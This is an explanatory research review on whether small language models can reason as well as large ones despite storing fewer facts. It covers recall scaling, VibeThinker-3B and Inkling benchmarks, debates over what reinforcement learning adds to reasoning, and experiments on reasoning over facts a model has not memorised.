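Small models' recall could have stayed flat even if they had room to store more facts. Developers may have had little reason to teach them the founding years of obscure museums. Newer models may also decline to answer more often when they are unsure, which lowers their scores even if they have stored as many facts as older models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of Li's fifth-tier questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 percent. These models are not open-weight, so they were not part of the trend, but a similar rise in refusals among open-weight models could hide some gains in stored knowledge.

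Sturb and LawrenceC point out that small models may have improved because developers used more and more computing power to train them. Rising density therefore doesn't mean that reasoning now takes little compute to train. If more compute explains the improvement, tracking training compute, as some laws do, might reveal progress that a forecaster who tracks only model size would miss.

Some evidence also suggests that more thinking adds little to factual recall. Li tested 30 models with and without extended thinking, which raised recall by an average of 2.3 points and made no difference on the hardest tier. The "Pro" versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI gives more time to reason, scored only about 1 point above the ordinary versions. There were exceptions, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gained 17.3 points from thinking. Presumably it had stored many facts that it could not retrieve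 without thinking.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Comparisons between finished models leave much uncontrolled, because developers change the training data and methods along with the size. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained their own models instead. They relied on a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training text

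With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. For example, 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP is enough to train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. The error is lowest at some size between a model too small to learn much and one trained on too little text.

Roberts and colleagues looked for this point at nine compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, with models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. They used 19 datasets, some of factual questions and others of programming tasks. They formed their hypothesis on one group of datasets and checked it on another, to avoid mistaking noise for a pattern.

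Models did best on factual questions with more parameters than the usual balance between parameters and data, which developers choose by measuring error on general text. They did best on code with fewer parameters and more data. Part of this difference came from the training text, about 58 percent of which was rich in facts, while only 20 percent contained code. When Roberts and colleagues gave a skill a larger share of the text, the best model size for that skill increased. But when they compared the two skills at equal shares, the best model for factual questions still had more parameters. They suspect that facts are harder to compress.

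The experiment controls for more than any comparison of finished models does, but it is only indirect evidence about reasoning. The researchers used code as a stand-in because reasoning is hard to define, but code also contains plenty to memorise, such as the names of functions in popular libraries. They measured the probability the models assigned to the correct answer, without letting them work through the problem first, and none of the models had reasoning training. They corrected for the mix of data only at the smallest budget.

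The differences were also modest. Changing which skills the test data represented shifted the best model size by more than 30 percent at the smallest budget and by more than 10 percent at the three largest. Those shifts matter to a developer, but they don't come close to showing that a model that reasons well could be 100 times smaller than one that stores facts well.

### Reasoning without writing anything down

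Some reasoning seems to need a large number of parameters. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, asked how large a model must be to draw conclusions from stored facts without a chain of thought. They trained models from scratch on lists of statements that each relate two things, such as "A is B's father" and "B is C's father". They then tested the models on statements that followed from the list but were not in it, such as "A is C's grandfather". For each one, the model had to choose the right name from ten.

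Performance improved with model size only up to a point. Beyond that, larger models did no better, and did worse if they were trained for too long. The best size grew in proportion to the facts' graph search entropy, the researchers' measure of how uncertain the path is when one follows links from fact to fact. A model of the best size could handle at most about 0.008 bits of this entropy per parameter, or 24 million bits for a model with 3 billion parameters.

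That is 250 times less than the 2 bits of facts that a parameter can store. But the two numbers measure different things, so the ratio does not mean that reasoning needs 250 times as many parameters as factual knowledge. The main experiments also used artificial networks of facts, with random numbers instead of names.

Still, the result counts against the idea that all reasoning needs few parameters. A model that has to connect stored facts without writing out its steps needs more parameters as the facts become more numerous and interconnected. Writing out the steps probably helps, because the model can then reuse the same parameters for each step. The small models that have done best at reasoning all write at great length.

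### A 3-billion-parameter model at contest level

The most striking of these comes from Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company. Its researchers had already trained VibeThinker-1.5B, which showed that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could produce coherent chains of reasoning. In June 2026 Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, described a successor twice the size. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model from Alibaba, and trained it in several stages:

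1. They gathered problems in mathematics, programming and science, along with ordinary conversation. Stronger models wrote several solutions to each reasoning problem, and the researchers discarded the solutions that failed a check. The small model went through the whole collection five times.
2. It then trained on a harder selection, consisting of long solutions to problems that VibeThinker-1.5B got wrong in at least six of eight attempts.
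3. From the versions saved along the way, the researchers picked those that found the most valid solutions in each subject, and merged their parameters into one model.
4. Next came reinforcement learning on mathematics, then programming, then science. The model learned most from problems that it solved about half the time, because the researchers gave those the most weight. In mathematics they later added a small bonus for shorter correct answers.
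5. The researchers collected the best solutions from the reinforcement learning stages and trained a single model on them. A last round of reinforcement learning taught it to follow instructions.

The finished model did about as well on AIME 2026 as DeepSeek V3.2, which is more than 200 times larger. The table compares its scores (in percent) with those of a similarly sized model from Alibaba, as well as DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose size Google has not disclosed. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OJBench consists of difficult programming-contest problems.

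| Test | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 84.0 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3 | 73.8 | 90.2 | 97.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 48.7 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2 | 62.0 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| OJBench | 38.6 | 23.5 | 48.4 | 58.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 70.2 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 91.9 |

Xu and colleagues also tried the model on eight LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. It made four attempts at each of 32 problems, and 123 of the 128 programs (96.1 percent) passed every test. Claude Opus 4.6, a far more general model, produced 111 passing programs. The problems were new, so the model can't have memorised the answers, although it had certainly practised the methods that help in such contests.

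To explain the results, the researchers propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, which divides abilities by how they use parameters. Reasoning with checkable answers is "parameter-dense" because it consists of searching, meeting constraints, correcting errors and combining steps, which a model can compress into a small core and reuse on every problem. Broad knowledge is "parameter-expansive" because it covers a huge number of separate facts, concepts and unusual cases that can't be compressed in this way. On this view, VibeThinker-3B does well in contests because it has the reasoning core, but falls behind on GPQA-Diamond because it lacks broad knowledge.

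### Does the hypothesis hold up?

The scores show that 3 billion parameters are enough for very good contest mathematics. They fit the rest of the hypothesis less well.

VibeThinker-3B trails Gemini 3 Pro by 21.7 points on GPQA-Diamond, which Xu and colleagues attribute to missing knowledge. But it trails by almost as much, 20.2 points, on OJBench, which is pure contest programming and should depend on the compact reasoning core. It also trails on HMMT and IMO-AnswerBench. The two models look equal mainly on AIME, where both score too close to the maximum to show much difference. Size may therefore still matter for the hardest reasoning.

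GPQA-Diamond is also a poor measure of knowledge, because its questions require reasoning too. Qwen3.5-4B beats VibeThinker-3B on it by 6 points, despite having only a third more parameters and being much worse at mathematics. The difference in size is probably too small to explain the gap. Alibaba may have trained its model on more science, while VibeThinker-3B was built from a model specialised in code. Li's results also suggest that GPQA-Diamond scores depend on more than size. Among 30 models, size accounted for only 52 percent of the variation, and models of the same size have improved quickly. A test of pure recall, such as SimpleQA, would have been more informative, but Xu and colleagues don't report results from one.

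Their experiment with extra thinking gives the hypothesis some support. The model attempted each problem 32 times and picked out five important claims from each attempt. It then tried to refute them, and each attempt counted towards the final answer according to a reliability score:

reliability = (share of claims that survived)⁵

An attempt with one bad claim out of five gets a weight of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, compared with 1 for an attempt with none. This method removed about half of the remaining errors on AIME 2026 and 57 percent of those on HMMT, but only 9 percent of those on GPQA-Diamond. We would expect this if many of the GPQA errors come from missing facts, which more thinking can't supply. But some could come from reasoning that is too hard for the model, since the method also removed only 18 percent of the errors on IMO-AnswerBench, where missing facts are an unlikely explanation.

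VibeThinker-3B's training also limits what its success can show. The model learned from solutions written by stronger models. Whatever later reinforcement learning added, its success shows that a model with few parameters can hold good methods once other models have found them. This suggests that capable small reasoning models will tend to arrive after capable large ones, and that the delay may be short.

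Xu and colleagues did not measure the model's recall before and after their training, so we can't tell whether its knowledge stayed the same while its reasoning improved. The base model had also been through ordinary pretraining, so the results don't show how well a model would reason if it had learned few facts.

Sebastian Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, notes further limits. The rival models' scores come from many different reports and leaderboards, so small differences mean little. The researchers also did not remove the training stages one at a time to see what each contributed, or train a larger model the same way to see how much the extra parameters help. The model's developers recommend it for mathematics, programming and science problems with checkable answers, and state that they did not train it to use tools or to carry out programming projects on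 its own. Unlike contest problems, most practical tasks do not contain all the information needed to solve them.

### Two models from one lab

A later pair of models allows a closer comparison. In July 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, and two weeks later Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion. The lab tested both on the same benchmarks (scores in percent):

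| Test | Inkling-Small | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| AIME 2026 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 90.2 | 86.3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 40.1 | 36.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 20.6 | 43.9 |

The smaller model is better at most of the reasoning tests but recalls fewer than half as many facts. *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports the same pattern. The smaller model scores higher on GPQA-Diamond (89 percent against 87) and on three other tests of science and coding, but it gets only 31 percent of the questions right on the firm's own test of factual knowledge, against 40 percent for Inkling. That 9-point gap is about what Li's line predicts for two models of these sizes. The match is partly luck,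 since the tests differ and the gap on SimpleQA Verified is 23 points.

This pair is better evidence than VibeThinker-3B that reasoning and recall can diverge, because both models come from the same lab and one of the tests measures only recall. It also confirms that GPQA-Diamond is a poor measure of how well a model recalls rare facts, since the model with much worse recall scored higher on it.

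But the two models differed in more than size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) explains that the lab had improved its methods by the time it began training the smaller model. It changed the mix of pretraining data, used Inkling as a teacher for part of the later training, and then spent two more weeks on reinforcement learning for programming tasks. Inkling might well regain its lead in reasoning if it were trained with the same improvements. The comparison does show that these improvements were enough to make up, in reasoning but not in factual recall, for having 700 billion fewer parameters.

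The larger model also kept its lead on one test that does not mainly measure recall. In τ³-Banking, a model has to carry out tasks for a bank's customers. Artificial Analysis reports scores of 24 percent for Inkling and 15 percent for Inkling-Small, but does not explain the gap.

Other models in the model card show that size determines recall only loosely over a narrow range. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, almost the same as Inkling-Small, and scores 34.1 percent on SimpleQA Verified. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has 397 billion and scores 26.0 percent, while MiniMax M2.7 has 230 billion and scores 13.5 percent. Li's trend is clear because it covers models that differ in size by a factor of more than 10,000. Between models of similar size, training data and how often a model guesses can easily matter more. Size limits how much factual knowledge a model can hold, and most models are probably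 well below that limit.

Even when compressed, Inkling-Small needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, which few individuals own. VibeThinker-3B takes up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it can run on an ordinary laptop.

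## Does reinforcement learning create reasoning ability or bring out what pretraining left?

Small models such as VibeThinker-3B reason well partly because of reinforcement learning. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether this training teaches models new methods or makes them more consistent in using methods they learned in pretraining. If it can only bring out existing ability, then pretraining limits how much reasoning can improve, and pretraining is also where a model learns most of its facts.

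### One step of training

In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, the model attempts the same problem several times. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

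Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The procedure adjusts the parameters to make the text of the successful attempts slightly more likely and that of the failed ones slightly less likely. It does this for many problems at once and repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times.

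The reward is a crude signal. In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out that it arrives only at the end of an answer, so it does not show which steps helped. If a correct solution includes a pointless step, training makes that step more likely too. Over many groups this tends to even out, because helpful steps appear more often in successes than in failures and pointless ones do not.

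If all eight attempts fail, the average reward and every advantage are 0, so the problem has no effect on the parameters. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. Even a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts will produce a success in fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight.

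### Why the number of attempts matters

Most of the dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 5 percent of its tries (p = 0.05), the chance that 64 tries all fail is 0.95^64, or about 4 percent, so at least one succeeds about 96 percent of the time. Researchers average this chance of at least one success over all the problems in a benchmark.

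Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves a problem, and pass@k for a large k is the usual estimate of whether it can solve the problem at all. Let p be the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. If training raises p from 0.05 to 0.5, pass@1 rises tenfold but pass@64 barely changes, because the base model already solved the problem in nearly every set of 64 attempts. Both measures rise if training raises p from 0 to 0.5. The question is therefore whether trained models solve problems that their base models fail to solve even in hundreds of attempts.

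Training can also lower p on some problems. Suppose a base model has p = 0.05 on each of two problems, and training raises p to 0.9 on one and lowers it to 0 on the other. Average pass@1 then rises from 5 to 45 percent, but pass@64 falls from 96 to 50 percent.

### The case that training brings out existing ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal on real benchmarks. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. They found the same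 pattern on programming problems and problems with pictures.

In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell steadily. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could solve. The base model was also quite likely to write the same solutions as the trained model, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

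Distillation had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model whether it had few attempts or many. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, mostly makes a model better at selecting among the ways it already has.

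Even if reinforcement learning only brings out ability that pretraining left in the model, there was still much more to bring out. In tests of six versions of reinforcement learning, the trained model's pass@1 (the share of problems solved in a single attempt) was always more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 attempts).

Some of the improvement may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter model through training. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the marks around a final answer. When the researchers artificially strengthened those features in the base model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose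 from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, close to the trained model's 17.5 percent. The share that was correct in any format changed much less. Longer training did improve the reasoning itself, with the share correct in any format rising from 30.0 to 40.8 percent after 2,000 further steps.

Du and colleagues also looked at 29 GSM8K word problems that another small model got wrong before reinforcement learning but solved after it. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the base model solved these problems on 23.5 percent of single attempts. GSM8K is too easy to give a model much chance to show a new ability.

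Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used harder problems, all 120 from four years of AIME, and asked how much of the base model's writing has to change. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside a version they had trained with reinforcement learning. In this hybrid, the base model wrote the answers except where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, in which case the trained model's choice was used.

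This happened at only about 4 percent of tokens, yet the hybrid got 18.4 percent of single attempts right, compared with 10.0 percent for the base model and 19.3 percent for the trained one. It had recovered about 90 percent of the gain. A separate run with more attempts gave these results (percent of problems solved):

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
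| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The base model can evidently carry on once it has made the right choices. But the answers were over 6,000 tokens long, so 4 percent is about 250 choices per answer, and they are hard to imitate. Starting every answer with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35 percent of the gain. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model stops to check its work, cut accuracy to 4.5 percent. The trained model had apparently learned when to stop and check, as well as many less noticeable word choices.

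Zhang and colleagues say their results do not settle whether training creates lines of reasoning the base model lacks, because no finite number of attempts reveals everything a model could write.

### Are the rare successes just luck?

A base model that is right once in 256 attempts may only have guessed. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 23 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64 percent chance in 1,024. Models don't guess evenly across that range, but base models give more varied answers than trained ones. In 16 attempts at a problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model gave 9.4 different final answers on average and the trained model gave 8.0. Luck could therefore explain some of the base model's recovery when k, the number of attempts, is large.

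Yue and colleagues tested for this by reading the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. The base model produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved on GSM8K, and for 5 of 6 on AIME 2024, excluding one unclear case. The trained model's results were similar (23 of 25 on GSM8K and 4 of 6 on AIME).

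The AIME sample is tiny. Programming is better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident. The base models overtook the trained ones there too, so most of the rare successes are probably not lucky guesses.

A model that produces the correct answer only once in 256 attempts may still be of little use, because somebody has to pick that answer out. This is easy for code that comes with tests and very hard for 256 different plans for a laboratory procedure. Training that makes the model succeed dependably makes a great practical difference, even if it creates no new ability.

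A run of failures can also mislead, because a model that fails a problem 1,024 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 0.3 percent. At that rate, about 1 in 20 sets of 1,024 attempts would contain no successes.

### The case that training builds new methods

One possible objection to these findings is that the training was too short. *ProRL* (2025), as described by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. The late gains that Du and colleagues saw are consistent with this, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result.

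A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows exactly what an ordinary base model learned in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing functions that change one string of letters into another. One might reverse a string, for example, and another might double every letter. They first taught the model each function separately, by ordinary next-token prediction. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that applied one function to the result of another.

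The model learned to solve new combinations, including chains longer than any in its reinforcement learning. It could also combine operations in a different task if it could already perform each one. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. They also argue that earlier studies found no new ability because those studies used tasks on which the base model already did well given many attempts.

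Other experiments have found that reinforcement learning needs more of a start than this:

- *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended a model's skill to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had first seen worked examples with two parts. Without those, it did not improve, although it could do every part separately.
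- *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69 percent on each of them but usually failed when a problem needed two together. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.
- Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, had models write programs for grid puzzles. A handful of worked examples that offered no shortcut was enough to teach the models to combine operations. Reinforcement learning preserved this skill but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

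The choice of training problems explains part of the disagreement. Reinforcement learning on separate skills is a poor way to teach a model to combine them, as Yuan and colleagues also found, and *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. The models' earlier training may explain more. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, whose training text may already have included many examples of combining skills.

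To rule this out, Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar of 20 symbols. Its rules replace a string with a single symbol. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and finally "a". The pretraining data contained only single steps, forwards and backwards. During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one particular symbol, and the reward depended only on the final symbol and the layout of the steps. The model could write at most 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

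On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the base model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to take shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". The researchers knew every rule, so they could check that the shortcuts were valid. Single steps were more common than shortcuts in the successful answers until about 12,500 rounds of training.

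Comparing successful attempts with failed ones seems to have been important. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate its own successful answers, it improved quickly and then levelled off, and its answers contained many invalid shortcuts. Imitation copies everything in a successful answer, including the mistakes. GRPO also makes a step less likely if it is more common in failures than in successes.

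The result also held in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on simplifying logic circuits. The researchers first taught it to remove one gate at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 problems short enough for this method, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four levels of increasing difficulty, within 16 attempts. It also replaced "X or (Y xor Y)" with "X", a shortcut the training had never required, and did so correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

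This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can build a method the base model practically never uses. However, the base model failed these problems mainly because its output length was limited. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of them one step at a time.

Cai and colleagues tried to push models past their limits. They gave each of five models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 256 attempts at every training problem. For each model, they picked 10 problems it had rarely solved and 10 it had not solved, and trained it on a teacher's solutions to those 20. They then applied reinforcement learning, and ran the whole cycle three times. On three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

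Before this training, the five models together had 538 failures, where a failure is a problem that one model could not solve in 256 attempts. After training, they solved 226 of those, but the total fell only to 350, so they must also have failed on 38 problems that they could solve before.

The teacher's solutions make this result hard to interpret, since Yue and colleagues agree that a teacher can extend what a model can do. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, yet it scored 0 percent on AIME 2024 with a single attempt. Limits on length or format probably held it back, and some of the gain may come from learning to work within them. The experiment does suggest that a few dozen worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, can enable a model to solve many problems that it would not solve with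 reinforcement learning alone.

### How often a method must succeed before training picks it up

Both sides agree that reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many it needs. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million text games in which a player must get past obstacles such as a locked chest. Normally, a key opens the chest four times out of five. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is more likely to work than the key.

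The researchers controlled how often the games in the pretraining data showed a player switching tools at the right time. Before reinforcement learning began, they calculated how many groups of attempts should contain at least one win from switching. If an attempt at problem i has a chance qᵢ of winning that way, and each group has N attempts, then:

expected successful groups = sum over all groups of [1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N]

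Each term is the pass@k formula, applied to one method of solving the problem and one group. Across 400 training runs, the expected number of successful groups predicted well whether a model would learn to switch. With about 10 expected successful groups, 1 run in 10 learned to switch. Half did with about 35, and 9 in 10 did with about 80. In another 910 runs with different model sizes and training settings, some settings changed how many groups a run needed, but the expected number of successful groups remained a better predictor than the number of attempts or problems.

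When the pretraining data showed the switch in 1 of every 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training made the switch rarer, because the key still won most games and so became more likely. In these runs reinforcement learning only strengthened existing habits, as Yue and colleagues describe. But when the models pretrained on the 1 in 232 data got four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. A short run can therefore make a learnable method look impossible to learn.

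Successes on some problems also helped with others. A model usually learned to switch tools for all nine obstacles in the test or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Its successes on other obstacles had taught it a general rule, to try the other tool when the usual one fails. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model solve problems on which it had no successes.

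This does much to reconcile the two views. Suppose that a useful method succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. A base model given 1,024 attempts would have only about a 10 percent chance of showing it, so a researcher might conclude that the model lacks the method. But if a training run needs 35 groups of 16 attempts with at least one success in each, it would get them from about 22,000 groups, or 350,000 attempts. Training would seem to have created the method, although it began with rare successes. Abdulsalam and colleagues' base model failed all of its roughly 33,000 attempts on the hardest problems, which is consistent with a success rate just below 1 in 10,000. Most of its reinforcement learning used easier problems, where the model could have found its shortcuts.

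The figure of 35 can't be assumed to hold elsewhere, because it comes from a single invented world and from models with at most 85 million parameters. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wanted to repeat the test on a 7-billion-parameter model, but the model could not yet play whole games reliably. They also studied only a single choice between two tools. A proof that requires ten unusual ideas in the right order may have a success rate so low that no practical amount of training would find it, unless the model can learn the ideas one at a time from easier problems.

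### What this means for independence

Reinforcement learning is a slow way to learn facts. Each attempt gets a right-or-wrong verdict, which carries at most 1 bit of information, and specifying a founding year takes about 9 bits. One of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' standard runs, with 102,400 attempts, could convey at most about 11,000 founding years even if every question were about dates, a tiny fraction of what even a small model can store. The model also has to produce a fact before training can reinforce it, and a blind guess at a founding year is right only about once in 500 tries. Training on mathematics and code doesn't reward such guesses. Distillation can add more facts because the teacher's text may contain some that the model has not seen.

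This argument is based on how the training works, not on measurements, but it supports the claim that reasoning can improve a great deal after pretraining while factual knowledge stays almost the same.

Pretraining partly determines how far reasoning can later improve, though apparently more through the methods a model learns than through the facts. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often their pretraining data showed several reductions in a row. Models that had seen few such sequences never reliably learned shortcuts. A model that had seen more reductions overall, but mostly scattered ones, did little better, so the models needed to have seen steps that built on one another.

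The grammar and the tool puzzles contained no facts about the real world, so reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning without such facts, at least in settings that simple. These experiments do not show how many facts a developer could leave out of ordinary pretraining text.

A base model's rare successes help forecasters estimate what it could soon do after reasoning training. Testing the model with only one attempt per problem will underestimate this. Hundreds of attempts per problem give a better estimate, but not an upper limit, because during training the model can learn methods too rare to appear in the test and apply them to new problems.

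## How well can a model reason about facts it has not stored?

Small models can reason well, but they have little room for facts, and reinforcement learning adds few. A developer might therefore let a model look up most facts instead of trying to store them. For this to work, the model would have to find the right facts and reason about them as well as it does about facts it remembers.

### The "cognitive core"

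Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills a model with knowledge, and it builds up general methods for solving problems. Karpathy wants to keep the methods and remove most of the knowledge, leaving what he calls a "cognitive core". He thinks the knowledge may do harm, because models rely on it too much and cope badly with anything unlike the text on the internet. People are bad at memorising, which he considers an advantage because it forces them to find general patterns.

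Andrej Karpathy guesses that a very good core might need only a billion parameters. If asked for a fact, it would detect that it hadn't stored the answer and look it up. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, on *LessWrong*, quotes an earlier remark of his about a model that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability".

Karpathy argues that today's models are much larger because they learn from very poor-quality internet text and use most of their parameters to memorise it. Developers need large models to turn this text into something better. In a 2024 post on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Karpathy says that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data, so models must get larger before they can get smaller. He expects developers to distil the core from a larger model, much as VibeThinker-3B learned from stronger models' solutions.

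Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a similar ideal in June 2025: "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities". According to BigDATAwire (2025), he said that OpenAI was not about to release one. The model would have access to every imaginable tool and could take in 1 trillion tokens of text at once, about a fifteenth of the amount used to train Meta's Llama 3. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI's enterprise business surging, says Altman*, he added that it would not matter whether the model itself had the knowledge.

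In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Sean Goedecke doubts that a model can reason without stored facts, though he sees why people would want one that could. A model that picks out the most important email in an inbox shouldn't need parameters that store the order of England's kings, and a quick search is far more efficient on the rare occasions when that order matters. But people learn methods from concrete examples and only later apply them more generally. If a model's methods depend on its examples in the same way, removing the examples could remove the methods too.

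Merullo and colleagues' editing experiment is only weak evidence against this worry, because the edited model that could still reason logically had also kept most of its facts.

### The same world with different names

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models depend on stored facts. It used 161,000 facts from Wikidata to produce two collections of over 6,000 linked documents. The collections had the same sentences and links, but one used real names and the other used invented names and different dates. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent and Toronto became Metrovale, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. In the invented version, models could still use general knowledge, such as that hospitals have doctors, but not what they had stored about particular people and places.

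In the first task, models answered 1,200 questions that each combined two to four facts from different documents. One asked for the namesake of Ryan Reynolds's birthplace, Vancouver, which is named after the explorer George Vancouver. In the other collection, the actor is Derek Veylan and his birthplace is Metronis, named after the explorer Altheon Metronis. This version requires the same reasoning steps, but a model can complete them only if it has read the documents.

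The researchers then measured how much the stored facts helped:

knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

The scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and sources | Real names | Invented names | Knowledge advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, memory only | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
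| GPT-5-mini, searching and reasoning in turn | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, right documents supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, memory only | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, one search | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, searching and reasoning in turn | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, right documents supplied | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

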